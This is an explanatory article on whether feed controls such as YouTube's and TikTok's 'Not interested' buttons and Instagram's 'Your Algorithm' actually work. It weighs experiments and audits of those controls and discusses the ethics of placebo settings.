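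Hsu and colleagues think placebo settings for feeds are rarely ethical but offer two possible exceptions. In the first, a user with an eating disorder keeps searching for videos about dieting and exercise, and the platform quietly ignores her requests to see more of them. In the second, someone has spent too long scrolling through bad news, and the refresh button falsely reports that there is nothing new. They argue that users would approve of the placebo in both cases because it protects their health.

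The benefit in these arguments comes from withholding harmful content, and the user's feeling of control adds nothing to it, so they don't really support placebo controls. A platform could withhold the same videos and tell the user why. Secrecy has a practical advantage, since a user who knows about the limit may look for a way round it. But it also means overriding people's wishes without telling them, which needs a much stronger defence than a crosswalk button does.

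Medicine has a stricter standard. The American Medical Association prohibits doctors from giving placebos without the patient's informed consent. But in a 2013 survey of patients that Hsu and colleagues cite, 76% found a placebo acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help, and about 21% said it was never acceptable. A social media company could not honestly claim that certainty, because its users come for news, friends, entertainment and much else, and no single deception is likely to suit them all. A false popularity slider could also mislead someone who relies on the feed to learn what other people think.

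The small effect in the 2025 experiment further weakens the case for placebos, since deception that brings almost no benefit is hard to justify. Hsu and colleagues also argue that their findings strengthen the case for regulators to act, because expectations about a setting affect how people judge a product. This argument is less convincing, because an effect this small is poor evidence that a fake slider changes anyone's behaviour in ways that matter.

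Better evidence of harm comes from privacy settings. In one experiment, people who had more detailed control over what they shared chose to share more. Facebook let users limit their data to "Friends Only" but still passed it to apps that their friends used, and it settled the case for $5 billion. Users who relied on that setting could be harmed by being wrong about what it did, even if it made them no more satisfied with Facebook.

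Deception can also make working settings less useful. Hsu and colleagues warn of a "nocebo" effect, in which people who have learned to distrust controls benefit less from them. For example, some users already believe that they will keep seeing personalized ads after turning them off.

Designers could instead let people see what a control does. Vaccaro told Baxt that designs may hide too much of their workings, and that users might do better if they could notice problems as they happen, as a driver notices a rattle in a car. *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes a similar approach on Bluesky, a social network like Twitter. The system turned people's reactions to posts into explicit preferences, ranked posts by fixed rules and let people inspect the results. Ten participants compared three versions with increasingly rich controls. Their experience depended more on whether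 they could check and fix the results than on how many controls they had. The sample is very small, but anyone who checked the results of a random slider in this way would find that it did not work.

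## The "Not interested" buttons on YouTube and TikTok

Unlike the Bluesky users who tried Pilot, people who press "Not interested" on YouTube or TikTok can't inspect what it does to their feed. Researchers have measured the effect for them, but the results seem to conflict. Among thousands of volunteers, YouTube's button prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, but when scripted accounts pressed it repeatedly, it removed 88% of a topic's videos from the homepage. Both results are probably right, and the difference between them helps explain why users have such mixed opinions of the button.

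Both platforms use a recommender, software that selects and ranks the items in a feed. Pressing "Not interested" is an explicit signal, meaning feedback a user gives the recommender on purpose. Watching a video to the end or skipping it is an implicit signal, from which the recommender infers what the user likes.

### Mozilla's experiment with volunteers

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports an experiment that Mozilla ran on YouTube with 22,722 volunteers. They installed a browser extension that randomly assigned each of them to one of six groups. For five of the groups, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos and recommendations. In four of those, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals: "Don't recommend channel", "Not interested", "Dislike", or removal of the video from the person's watch history. In the fifth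 group the button did nothing, and the sixth had no button.

The button that did nothing was a placebo control. It served as a baseline for what YouTube recommended when people had rejected a video but the company had received no signal.

Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covers data from December 2021 to June 2022. Only 6,147 of the volunteers rejected any videos, and they rejected about five each. The researchers paired each rejected video with every video YouTube later recommended to the same person, and counted the recommendation as bad if the two were too similar. For example, after one person rejected a video about frightening twist endings in horror films, YouTube recommended another from the same channel about frightening opening scenes. Research assistants judged the similarity of 44,434 pairs, and a machine learning model trained on their judgements estimated it for the rest.

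All four signals had some effect. According to *Does this button work?*, Mozilla's web page about the results, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations compared with the button that did nothing, removal from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

Tubefilter (2022) reported some of the rates behind these percentages. With the inactive button, 39% of pairs were bad. The rate was 35% after "Dislike" or "Not interested" and 28% after removal from the history. (The article describes the 39% as a share of participants, but it is a share of video pairs.)

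These rates greatly overstate how often YouTube's recommendations were bad, because the research assistants mostly judged pairs chosen to include many likely bad ones. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the chapter on the experiment, estimates that about 2.3% of all pairs were bad for people with the inactive button. The comparison between groups is still fair. But if "Not interested" also prevents 11% of bad recommendations in ordinary use, it reduces them from 23 in a thousand to about 20.

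"Don't recommend channel" is the easiest of the four controls to check because its intended effect is the clearest. With the inactive button, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. With "Don't recommend channel", the figure was about 0.1%. The button therefore cut recommendations from rejected channels by roughly three quarters, although its name suggests that it should stop them all. Mozilla could not rule out that some people kept watching the channel, for example after finding it through search, but thought this unlikely to explain every case. The button also reduced recommendations of similar videos from other channels.

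The web page also says that bad recommendations resurfaced over time, but in the data they became less common as more time passed after a rejection, and the effect of the signals did not change much. The page's example, which isn't typical of the data, is a person who removed a video about what happened to the bones of a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended this person videos about a dad who drank a lava lamp, a man who drank six glowsticks, and many other people whose organs shut down.

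### What the volunteers believed

Mozilla also asked people who downloaded the extension to describe a time when they had tried to control their recommendations. Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’* reports on the 2,757 who replied. Of those who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3% felt that their recommendations had not changed at all, 27.6% felt that they had changed, and 23.0% described mixed results.

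People who install an extension called RegretsReporter probably have more complaints about YouTube than most, and Mozilla does not present them as typical users, so their descriptions are more useful than the percentages. Among those with mixed results, 23.7% said that unwanted videos went away at first and then gradually returned. Another 12.3% said that "Don't recommend channel" removed the channel but that similar videos kept coming from others, which is roughly what the experiment found. One woman who had tried to get rid of music theory videos said they had gone from half of her homepage to "maybe like 1/6th". That two-thirds drop was larger than any signal achieved on average in the experiment, but she was still only partly satisfied.

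Many people no longer relied on the buttons alone. There were 224 mentions of deliberately avoiding or ignoring certain videos, 184 of using search to influence recommendations, and 73 of opening a separate account to watch particular videos. Some people avoided videos they wanted to see, including one who feared that a single click would bring politically extreme recommendations. These people thought their clicks influenced YouTube too much and their complaints too little.

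About half of the survey respondents who had used the controls reported a change or a mixed result, and in Mozilla's experiment every signal reduced bad recommendations. Mozilla contradicts both results on its web page, where it summarizes the survey by saying that people feel the controls don't change their recommendations at all, and adds, "They're right." People who saw no change probably underestimated their influence, slightly if they had pressed "Not interested" and considerably if they had blocked channels. But the survey covered past attempts of all kinds, so nobody can match a person's belief with the effect of their own clicks.

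An 11% reduction is also very hard to notice, because someone who would have seen nine unwanted videos still sees eight, and the platform doesn't tell her that it left one out.

### YouTube's reply

In Deccan Herald's *YouTube's dislike button rarely shifts recommendations, researchers say*, YouTube spokesperson Elena Hernandez said that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" and that doing so could create echo chambers. According to ForkLog (2022), she added that the buttons affect only particular videos and channels. YouTube also said that Mozilla had ignored how YouTube's systems work and that YouTube's own surveys found users generally satisfied with their recommendations.

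YouTube's objection to Mozilla's measure has some merit. Mozilla counted every similar video that appeared after a single press as a failure, no matter how much later it appeared, and concedes that one press perhaps shouldn't suppress a topic permanently. A person may reject a film review because it is badly made and still want other film reviews.

But by YouTube's description, the "Not interested" button does very little. Someone who presses it on war footage is unlikely to object only to that one clip, so if the button affects nothing else, its label is misleading. The company's satisfaction surveys don't resolve this problem either, since people can enjoy a feed they have no control over. There is also evidence from the same year that the button does affect whole topics, at least when someone presses it many times.

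### Forty attempts to remove a topic

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, ran a sock-puppet audit of YouTube in August 2022, using 140 accounts controlled by scripts. All but one ran successfully. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics (the alt-right, antitheism, the American political left or the American political right), for up to 30 minutes per video. The script then repeated a single action 40 times to try to remove the topic from the account's recommendations.

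An account that used "Not interested" opened the homepage, pressed the button on the first video from a channel on its topic, and refreshed the page. If there was no such video, it only refreshed. Other accounts used "Don't recommend channel" in the same way, disliked videos, deleted them from their history or watched politically neutral news. A control group only refreshed the page. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage, and the top ten beside one particular video, before the accounts watched anything, after they watched the 40 videos, and at the end.

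Watching a topic raised its average share of the homepage to between 20% and 37%. Clicking "Not interested" then cut that share by an average of 88%. Antitheist videos fell from 42% of the homepage to 2%, and alt-right videos from 18% to none. Videos from the political left fell less, from 28% to 10%. Each of these figures comes from five accounts with ten recommendations each, so 2% is a single video. Across the four topics, the accounts started with roughly 57 unwanted videos among 200 recommendations and ended with about seven. Accounts that only refreshed the page ended with slightly more unwanted videos than they started with.

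The "Not interested" button affected channels that the accounts had never rejected. After 40 rounds of "Don't recommend channel", the blocked channels had almost vanished from the homepage, but other channels on the same topic made up 16% to 24% of it. After "Not interested", those other channels made up at most 10%. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the buttons act only on particular videos and channels.

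By contrast, none of the actions significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video. With "Not interested", the topic's share of these recommendations fell by 9% on average, though it rose for antitheism. This was a severe test because the playing video was itself on the unwanted topic, which gave YouTube a strong reason to suggest more of the same. Liu and colleagues conclude that the current video probably affects these recommendations more than anything the user did earlier. A person who presses "Not interested" on the homepage and then opens a video on the topic will probably see more of it alongside.

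### How well people know and rate the buttons

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States, weighting the answers by age and gender to represent American users more closely. Only people who had used a button to try to stop unwanted recommendations rated how well it worked, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The table shows their ratings beside the results of the two experiments.

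| Button | Bad recommendations prevented, volunteers | Fall in a topic's share of the homepage, scripted accounts | Users who knew of it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% | 4.10 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% | 3.76 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% | 3.42 |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% to 45% | 94% | 2.52 |

(The lower figure for "Dislike" is for disliking recommended videos, and the higher one is for disliking videos that the account had already watched.)

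Almost everyone knew about the "Dislike" button, which did poorly in both experiments, but about 44% did not know that "Not interested" existed. Among people who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it, so people were more likely to be held back by not knowing about the button than by not wanting to use it.

Convenience probably matters too. In Mozilla's experiment, people with the extra button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per thousand videos watched, compared with 37 for people who had only YouTube's own menus. People varied so much that this difference was not statistically reliable. When the researchers left out everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was reliable.

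Users rated "Not interested" below "Don't recommend channel", although it removed far more videos on a topic in the audit. Liu and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between belief and reality, but the ratings put the buttons in almost the same order as the results from Mozilla's volunteers. Only "Dislike" and "Not interested" are swapped, and they were one percentage point apart in Mozilla's results. With only four buttons, the similarity could be a coincidence. But people in the survey may also have used the buttons much as the volunteers did, occasionally and on a variety of videos. If so, they would have judged correctly what "Not interested" did for them and underestimated only what it could do with persistent use.

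Users can also check much more easily whether a channel is gone, because they know its name and will notice if it comes back. To judge "Not interested", they would have to decide which videos belong to a topic and count them all. People may simply rate a control higher when they can see its effect, as the players in the cooking game did with a partner that followed its settings.

### Why the two YouTube results differ

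Repetition is the most obvious difference. Mozilla's volunteers each rejected about five videos, on any subject, over as long as seven months. The scripted accounts had 40 opportunities to reject videos on one topic, in runs that averaged less than six hours.

The researchers also measured different outcomes. Mozilla compared each rejected video with everything YouTube recommended over the following weeks or months, both on the homepage and beside playing videos. Liu and colleagues measured how much of the homepage a topic took up immediately after the last attempt, so their 88% figure doesn't show whether the topic stayed away. Like Liu and colleagues, Mozilla found that the controls worked somewhat better on the homepage than beside a playing video.

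The volunteers kept up their usual YouTube habits, and some may have gone on watching videos like those they had rejected. They could also use YouTube's own buttons, even if they were in the group whose extension button did nothing, and this would have made the signals look weaker than they were. The scripted accounts had watched little except the unwanted topic and did nothing else while rejecting it, so YouTube had no competing evidence about what they wanted.

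Repetition alone cannot explain the results, because "Don't recommend channel" worked about equally well in both studies. Perhaps one press of that button has most of its possible effect, and users have to press it again for each new channel, while repeated presses of "Not interested" build up evidence against a topic. The channels that remained on the scripted accounts' homepages fit this explanation. But nobody has tested it by asking real users to press "Not interested" once, ten times or 40 times on the same topic.

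For now, Mozilla's figure is the better guide to what people achieve by pressing the buttons occasionally, and Liu's is the better guide to what a determined person could achieve on the homepage. Both studies stopped collecting data in 2022, and YouTube may have changed its recommender since then.

### Cloned accounts on TikTok

On YouTube, people can ignore a recommendation without opening it, but TikTok's main feed, the For You page, automatically plays one recommended video after another, so users react to each one by watching it or swiping it away. "Not interested" is harder to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

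To compare skipping a video with pressing the button, researchers need accounts with the same history up to that point. This is difficult on TikTok because chance affects which videos each account gets, so two accounts that follow the same rules soon have different histories. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem by copying accounts.

Researchers ran the TikTok app on simulated phones and recorded the messages it sent to the company's servers about which videos the account had watched or skipped. They then altered the messages to look as if they came from a new account and sent them again. TikTok rejects messages without a valid signature, so the researchers had the app on a simulated phone sign the altered ones. The new account acquired the old one's viewing history without playing any videos.

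To check that this worked, they made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. They retrieved the next 200 recommendations for each account without sending TikTok any data about whether the videos had been watched. The clones received about as many cooking videos as the original and far more than three new accounts did.

The main experiment used three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting. Kaplan and colleagues ran it five times for each, in three phases of 200 videos:

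1. **Building an interest.** An account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through its feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest.
2. **Rejecting the topic.** The researchers made four clones of that account. Two of them skipped every video. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested".
3. **Watching again.** One account from each pair carried on as before, and the other went back to watching the topic.

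A language model classified each video as on or off the topic using its description, hashtags and similar text. The model's labels agreed well with those of human judges, but it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the figures for cooking are probably a little low.

TikTok quickly showed accounts more of what they watched. In the first phase, accounts that watched videos on one topic got 89 out of 200 on that topic if it was cooking, 89 if it was betting and 76 if it was fitness. Accounts that skipped everything got 17 cooking videos and three each on betting and fitness.

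### Skipping compared with "Not interested"

Kaplan and colleagues measured the effect of rejection most directly in a separate test on cooking, with two cloned accounts for each behaviour and 200 videos per account.

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Share of the feed about cooking | Change compared with watching |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% | – |
| Skipped them | 16% | −47.5% |
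| Marked them "Not interested" | 4.75% | −84.4% |

Compared with watching, the contingency (ΔP) is about −0.15 for skipping and −0.26 for "Not interested". The accounts that used the button did not get significantly more cooking videos than accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. Six accounts is a small sample, but they viewed 1,200 videos in total and the differences are large.

In the fifteen runs of the main experiment, pressing "Not interested" and skipping both reduced the topic's presence over the 200 videos. "Not interested" reduced it more than skipping in ten runs: three for cooking, three for fitness and four for betting. In the other five, there was no reliable difference. The button had this advantage even though the accounts that pressed it watched each video first, so the explicit signal evidently outweighed the implicit signal of watching.

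As in the YouTube audit, a scripted account that consistently rejected one topic could remove most of it from the main feed. Neither result shows what happens when someone presses the button only a couple of times.

### When an account starts watching again

The third phase tested what happens when a user starts watching videos on a rejected topic again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if the account that resumed watching received reliably more videos on the topic than its twin, which was still rejecting them.

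| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The last column is somewhat uncertain because the paper's text mentions two relapses for "the cooking and fitness topics", which could mean two each or two altogether. Two each is more likely, since the chart's caption describes sports betting as relapsing less often after both kinds of signal, which would be untrue if cooking and fitness had relapsed only once each. On this reading, the topic came back in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in five of 15 after "Not interested".

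The word "relapse" suggests that TikTok pulls people back to something they had tried to leave. That may be fair for a person trying to stop gambling, because a weak moment or two could undo a long effort. But most people who start watching cooking videos again would want the feed to show them more. If it never responded, users who changed their minds would have less control.

The experiment can't separate these two possibilities very well because it compared accounts that resumed watching the topic with accounts that kept rejecting it, but not with new accounts being shown the topic for the first time. If the topic returned faster for the old accounts than it appeared for new ones, TikTok would seem to have retained the earlier interest, while a slower return would mean the rejections were still having some effect.

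The runs without a relapse also have more than one possible explanation. "Not interested" may have had a lasting effect on the account's recommendations, or it may have removed the topic so thoroughly that there was hardly anything on it to watch when the account tried to go back. It's also unclear why betting returned less often than fitness. The rarity of betting videos on TikTok doesn't seem to explain it, because accounts with no interest in either topic saw equally few of both.

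Kaplan and colleagues caution that their accounts never liked, shared or commented on anything, never followed anyone and never replaced the old interest with a new one. A real person who tires of cooking might start watching gardening videos, which could push cooking out of the feed without the button.

### How users see their control over TikTok

Many TikTok users doubt that "Not interested" works. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which people said they had used it on content that could harm them and kept getting more. These reports are consistent with the audit, because users may have pressed the button less often than a script would, kept watching similar videos, or expected more from it.

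The most detailed evidence about such expectations comes mainly from users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu, another Chinese platform. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 people for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* about how they tried to shape their feeds. Only one used TikTok, and the apps may respond differently to the same behaviour, so the interviews are better evidence of how people think about these controls than of what TikTok's button does.

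Twenty-one of the 34 people had marked posts "Not interested". One called it the most direct way to express dislike, but others found it slow or incomplete. Two said they had to use it several times before they saw much less of something, which fits the idea that presses add up. One of the two said it removed closely related posts but not loosely related ones, and she began to use it less. She suspected that the platform was cutting back slightly to test whether she would notice.

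Almost as many people, 20, deliberately ignored posts or swiped past them to show the recommender what they didn't like. Li and colleagues call this intentional implicit feedback, because it looks like ordinary browsing but the person means it as a message. Some preferred this to the button because it was quicker. One woman avoided "Not interested" because she believed that if many people pressed it, a post might not reach those who needed it.

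Swiping roughly halved the cooking videos in Kaplan's test, so people who rely on it are right that it can have an effect, at least if their app works like TikTok. But they give up a good deal of influence for convenience, because "Not interested" usually reduced a topic further and the topic came back less often. A swipe is also ambiguous, since the person may dislike the subject, have seen the video before or be in a hurry.

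Nineteen others tried to change their feeds by searching for something new. One woman had searched many times for an anime series, and her feed kept offering its merchandise even after she moved on to another series and searched for that. Twelve people had stopped using an app for a while or switched to a different one. One of them had watched a couple of videos about OpenAI and found his feed full of AI content. He took a break from the app and saw less of that content when he returned.

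Kaplan and colleagues point out that a change can be statistically significant and still fall short of what users expect. At the rate they measured in their cooking test, a user who marked every cooking video she saw "Not interested" would still get nine or ten in her next 200 videos, compared with 61 if she had kept watching them. A statistical test compares those two numbers, but she sees only the cooking videos that still appear, not the fifty or so that no longer do. The reduction is also gradual, so she may see several soon after first pressing the button and conclude that it is broken.

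The user asked for no cooking videos at all. The button may never achieve that for a common subject, since even the accounts that skipped everything from the start got 17 cooking videos in 200. Ten unwanted cooking videos are a small nuisance, but ten videos about dieting could harm someone recovering from an eating disorder, even if the button had blocked fifty more.

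## Asking Instagram and Facebook for topics in plain words

Pressing "Not interested" rejects one post without giving a reason, so the recommender has to infer it. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, now also lets people name the topic. Its "Your Algorithm" feature lists the interests that Meta's software has inferred from a person's activity, and the person can delete entries or type in new ones. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) tested the system behind the feature on Instagram users and found that typed requests do change the feed. But the results also imply that more than half of the requests that seemed to work would have seemed to work even if Instagram had ignored them.

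### What people can ask for

The feature started in the United States on December 10, 2025, and at first covered only Reels, Instagram's feed of short videos, according to Arab News' *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025). On June 10, 2026, Instagram extended it to the main feed and to Explore, the page for finding new accounts and posts. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* describes the feature as one system, so a topic added in one place affects all three.

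Facebook launched a version for its main feed and Reels on October 13. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that users can add or remove topics or tell a chatbot what they want. Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone presses "Not interested", so the recommender has less to infer.

Instagram limits what users can ask for. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter tried to add "ads" to the "see less" list and got an error message. Instagram accepted "sponsored content", though it may not act on every phrase it accepts. It also accepted "AI", but the reporter suspected this would reduce videos about AI, not videos made with it. In June, Bell (2026) noted in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users could not ask for more posts from accounts they follow.

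Some of these wishes have their own settings. Meta's *User Control* lists a chronological feed of followed accounts, a feed of favourite accounts, and controls for political and sensitive content. Since December 2026, American teenagers have also been able to opt out of Instagram's algorithm under Meta's settlement with state attorneys general. American adults cannot, according to *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* (Bell, 2026), whereas European law gives people a right to a feed without profiling.

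### The list of inferred interests

To produce the list, a language model reads a summary of the person's recent activity and proposes interests. The system then looks for actions by the person that support each interest, and drops any interest with fewer than three supporting actions.

Guo and colleagues asked 393 users to rate a total of 7,261 listed interests, and the users judged about 88.5% accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from videos they had watched without being interested in the subject, and another 29% were passing interests. Such mistakes are expected when a system infers preferences from implicit signals, and users could not find them without the list.

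The list is much less complete than it is accurate. The researchers compared people's profiles with fuller ones written by a language model. Requiring three pieces of evidence raised the share of correct interests from 69.9% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of the fuller profile that remained from 46.2% to 28.7%. Users see only some of what remains, and the recommender also has information about them that isn't in words, so the name "Your Algorithm" overstates what the list shows. For example, a woman who finds nothing about dieting on her list can't conclude that Instagram hasn't detected her interest in it.

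### From typed words to the feed

Suppose the woman who wanted lute videos types "lute music" into Instagram. The system converts the phrase to a standard form and checks it against Meta's content rules. If it passes, the system stores it separately from the interests it has inferred. Inferred interests can expire when the evidence for them fades, but the one she typed stays until she changes it.

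Next, the system has to find some lute videos. It has four ways to do this:

- It searches for her phrase, and for variations on it that suit her profile.
- It converts the phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and finds videos with similar numbers.
- It starts from related videos she has already watched and finds others that tend to attract the same people.
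- It uses a generative model to propose videos.

The third method has nothing to start from if she has never watched a lute video. A separate model discards off-topic candidates, and Instagram adds the rest to the videos it was already considering for her.

They would probably rank below those other videos, because the ranking depends heavily on past behaviour and she has no history with lutes. The system therefore gives them a temporary boost. It can also reserve a few of the top positions for topics people have recently requested, which guarantees those topics a place however low they would otherwise rank.

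Boosting every match could fill her feed with lute videos, so the system counts how many she has seen lately, including those it would have shown her anyway. It holds back further lute videos when the count is high and starts looking for more as the count falls. In a six-day experiment, updating these counts immediately instead of daily and adjusting the limits led to a 15.4% drop in Meta's measure of days when a topic flooded the feed.

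A user's own behaviour matters more as time passes. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that new topics on Facebook also get extra weight only for a limited period. On Instagram, the system prepares fresh videos in advance for an older topic only if recent views exceed some threshold. Guo and colleagues don't explain the threshold in detail, but it probably means that a request stays stored but loses much of its effect if the user doesn't watch the results. The implicit signal from viewing can then still override the explicit request, but later.

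### How many requests would have succeeded anyway

On average, 79.6% of the new interests a person added led to at least one matching video the same day. This figure covers one week on Instagram and only people who then watched more than ten videos that day.

As in the hypothetical guitar-video example, this success rate doesn't measure influence. To find out how often requests succeed without the system's help, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to five groups. The first had the full system, and each later group had one part fewer than the group before.

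| Part removed, in order | Fall in requests that brought a matching video the same day |
|---|---|
| Ranking boosts | 8.7 percentage points |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 percentage points |
| Filters for unwanted topics | No measurable change |
| Search for candidates | 13.7 percentage points |
| All of them | 33.5 percentage points |

The figure for each part depends on the order in which the researchers removed the parts. If they had removed the search first, the boosts would have had fewer videos to promote and might have looked less important.

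The total is easier to interpret. If about 80 in 100 requests succeed with everything switched on, and switching it all off lowers that number by 33.5, then about 46 in 100 succeed with everything off. On this estimate, 58% of the requests that seem to work would have seemed to work anyway. The contingency (ΔP) is about 0.34, close to the 0.30 in the guitar example.

The 46 is approximate because the experiment used a slightly narrower definition of success than the one behind the 79.6% figure. Guo and colleagues don't give the success rate under the narrower definition, and say only that a "substantial share" of requests succeeded with everything off. The main conclusion, that at least half of the apparent successes would have happened anyway, holds unless the full system's success rate under the narrower definition was below 67%.

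Ignored requests probably come true so often for several reasons. People ask for things they already like, which the recommender may have already detected. Many topics are common enough to turn up by chance, as cooking did for the TikTok accounts that skipped everything. Someone who has just typed "lute music" may also search for it or watch a lute video, which also affects what Instagram recommends. And a single matching video is enough for a request to count as met, so the experiment can't show whether the woman gets one lute video a day or fifteen. For a topic as rare as hers, the system may make much more difference than it does on average.

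Some of the matches are also wrong. A separate AI model checked samples of the videos and classified 87.2% as on the requested topic. Engadget's reporter asked for snowboarding and soon got a clip tagged "snowboarding" that showed freestyle skiing.

For users with everything switched off, the control was effectively a placebo. They could type in a topic and Instagram would accept it, but the system did nothing to deliver it. It would have been useful to ask both groups how much control they felt they had, but the paper doesn't measure whether users feel in control. If people judge control by success, as Jenkins and Ward's subjects did, the placebo group would probably have reported a fair amount of it, because nearly half of its requests were met anyway.

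Tags like the one on the skiing video could make this worse. Meta's system also matches ordinary recommendations to the topics people have requested. If the tags use the same matching, they will mark videos as results of a request even when those videos would have appeared without it.

When the feature reached all English-speaking users, Social Media Today wrote that it would give people "at least the illusion" of influence over their feeds. The experiment shows that the influence is real. A gain of 33.5 percentage points from a typed phrase is large, and a randomized comparison of users is stronger evidence than the scripted accounts that outside researchers have to rely on. But everyone who wrote the paper works for Meta, which chose what to measure and publish, and nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment.

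### Removing a topic

The evidence about removed interests is harder to use. Instagram already had a filter meant to keep them out of people's recommendations. In a separate randomised experiment, Guo and colleagues added a second measure that ranked videos similar to a removed topic lower, then counted how many removed interests still appeared.

| Time after removal | Removed interests that reappeared, compared with the filter alone |
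|---|---|
| Same day | 11.8% fewer |
| 7 days | 21.8% fewer |
| 14 days | 15.3% fewer |
| 28 days | 24.0% fewer |

The benefit evidently didn't wear off within a month. But these are relative reductions, and the paper doesn't report how often removed interests reappeared under the old filter. If 50 in 100 came back the same day then, about 44 would now, and if 10 did, about nine would.

The figures also don't show how much a person achieves by removing an interest, because both groups had the filter. The 11.8% isn't comparable to the similar 11% that Mozilla found for YouTube's "Not interested" button, because Mozilla compared its button with one that did nothing. Removal on Instagram could be far more effective than the 11.8% suggests, but the published results don't show whether it is. This gap matters because people who feel that a feed ignores them are often trying to get rid of something.

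### More likes, more skips

People's reactions to the videos they had asked for were mixed. Guo and colleagues looked at users with at least one added interest and compared the videos that matched those interests with the other videos recommended to the same users:

| | Videos matching an added interest | Other recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Share that users liked | 11.55% | 9.90% |
| "More like this" taps for every "less like this" tap | 6.44 | 2.95 |
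| Skipped within three seconds | 1.6 percentage points more | – |
| Viewing time | 10% less | – |

People approved of these videos more often but watched them for less time, perhaps because they ask for what they would like to be interested in and then watch something else. Someone may sincerely want more videos about learning Italian and still swipe past most of them. The videos may also have been worse, since the boosts and reserved positions promote videos that would otherwise have ranked lower, and some are off topic. The comparison wasn't randomised, so it can't separate these explanations.

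The requested videos did better on every measure than videos people found by searching. They got almost twice as many likes, fewer skips and 26% more viewing time. This is a less demanding comparison, since people often skim search results until they find the one they want.

The mixed reception could shorten a request's influence, because a recommender that learns mainly from viewing time could treat the skips as evidence that the person didn't mean what she typed. That reception also gives Meta a commercial reason to limit the feature. Social Media Today pointed out that letting people choose their topics could reduce how much they use Reels, but expected that most people would never bother to use it.

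### News readers with sliders

Researchers outside Meta have tested a similar control on a much smaller scale. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 102 American voters recruited online in late 2021. (This is not the team that audited YouTube.) The participants read political news on 11 topics, such as guns, taxes and healthcare, and each voted 30 articles up or down, which took about an hour.

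Half of them could only vote, while the other half also had sliders that showed how much of each topic the recommender was offering them and how liberal or conservative those articles were on average. Moving a slider changed the recommendations at once. The software opened the slider page after every five articles, and after three down-votes in a row, so nobody could overlook it.

The recommender ranked each article by a score:

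score = 0.4 × predicted chance of an up-vote + 0.6 × match with the reader's settings

The settings came from a questionnaire that everyone had filled in beforehand. Votes changed only the first part of the score, so more than half of the score stayed fixed for readers without sliders, which gave the sliders a large advantage from the start. The main outcomes also came from the 200 highest-ranked articles, the same ones whose average stance the sliders adjusted. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what people do with a powerful control than about whether such controls usually work.

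People used the sliders in different directions. Liu and colleagues scored how extreme the recommendations were from 0 (neutral) to 2 (strongly liberal or conservative). Among readers who started with medium or high scores, the sliders group moved about 0.4 points towards the centre, while the others changed little. Among those who started with the lowest scores, the sliders group became 0.15 points more extreme and the others became 0.12 points less extreme. These differences between the groups are suggestive at best, because none passes the paper's stricter threshold for multiple tests.

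The range of political views in the recommendations narrowed by about the same amount for readers with sliders and readers without them, yet both groups agreed afterwards that they had seen diverse perspectives. The researchers then showed the readers without sliders a chart of the political stances of the articles they had been given, and their agreement dropped substantially.

According to the paper's abstract, the more transparent system helped people realize they were in a filter bubble, meaning a feed that mostly repeats their own views. But the chart is what changed people's minds, and only the group without sliders saw it. Readers with sliders felt better informed about how news recommenders work, but they rated the diversity of their articles no differently from readers who could only vote. This may be because each slider showed an average, which can fall in the middle whether the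 articles are all moderate or split between the extremes.

Readers with sliders also enjoyed the system less. Liu and colleagues suggest that the sliders took too much effort, or that people used them to explore views they then found unpleasant. The forecasters and cooking-game players liked a machine more when they could adjust it, but unlike these readers, they weren't interrupted every few minutes to be asked whether they wanted to.

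## The European right to a feed without profiling

Someone who types a topic into Instagram's "Your Algorithm" still gets a feed that Meta ranks using a record of her behaviour. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives users of the largest ones a right to a feed without profiling. Facebook and Instagram users could switch to such a feed, but the apps went back to the ranked feed whenever the user closed and reopened them. In October 2025, a Dutch court ruled that this broke the law.

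### What the law requires

Article 38 of the DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each of their recommenders, at least one option that doesn't use profiling. The DSA uses EU data protection law's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour.

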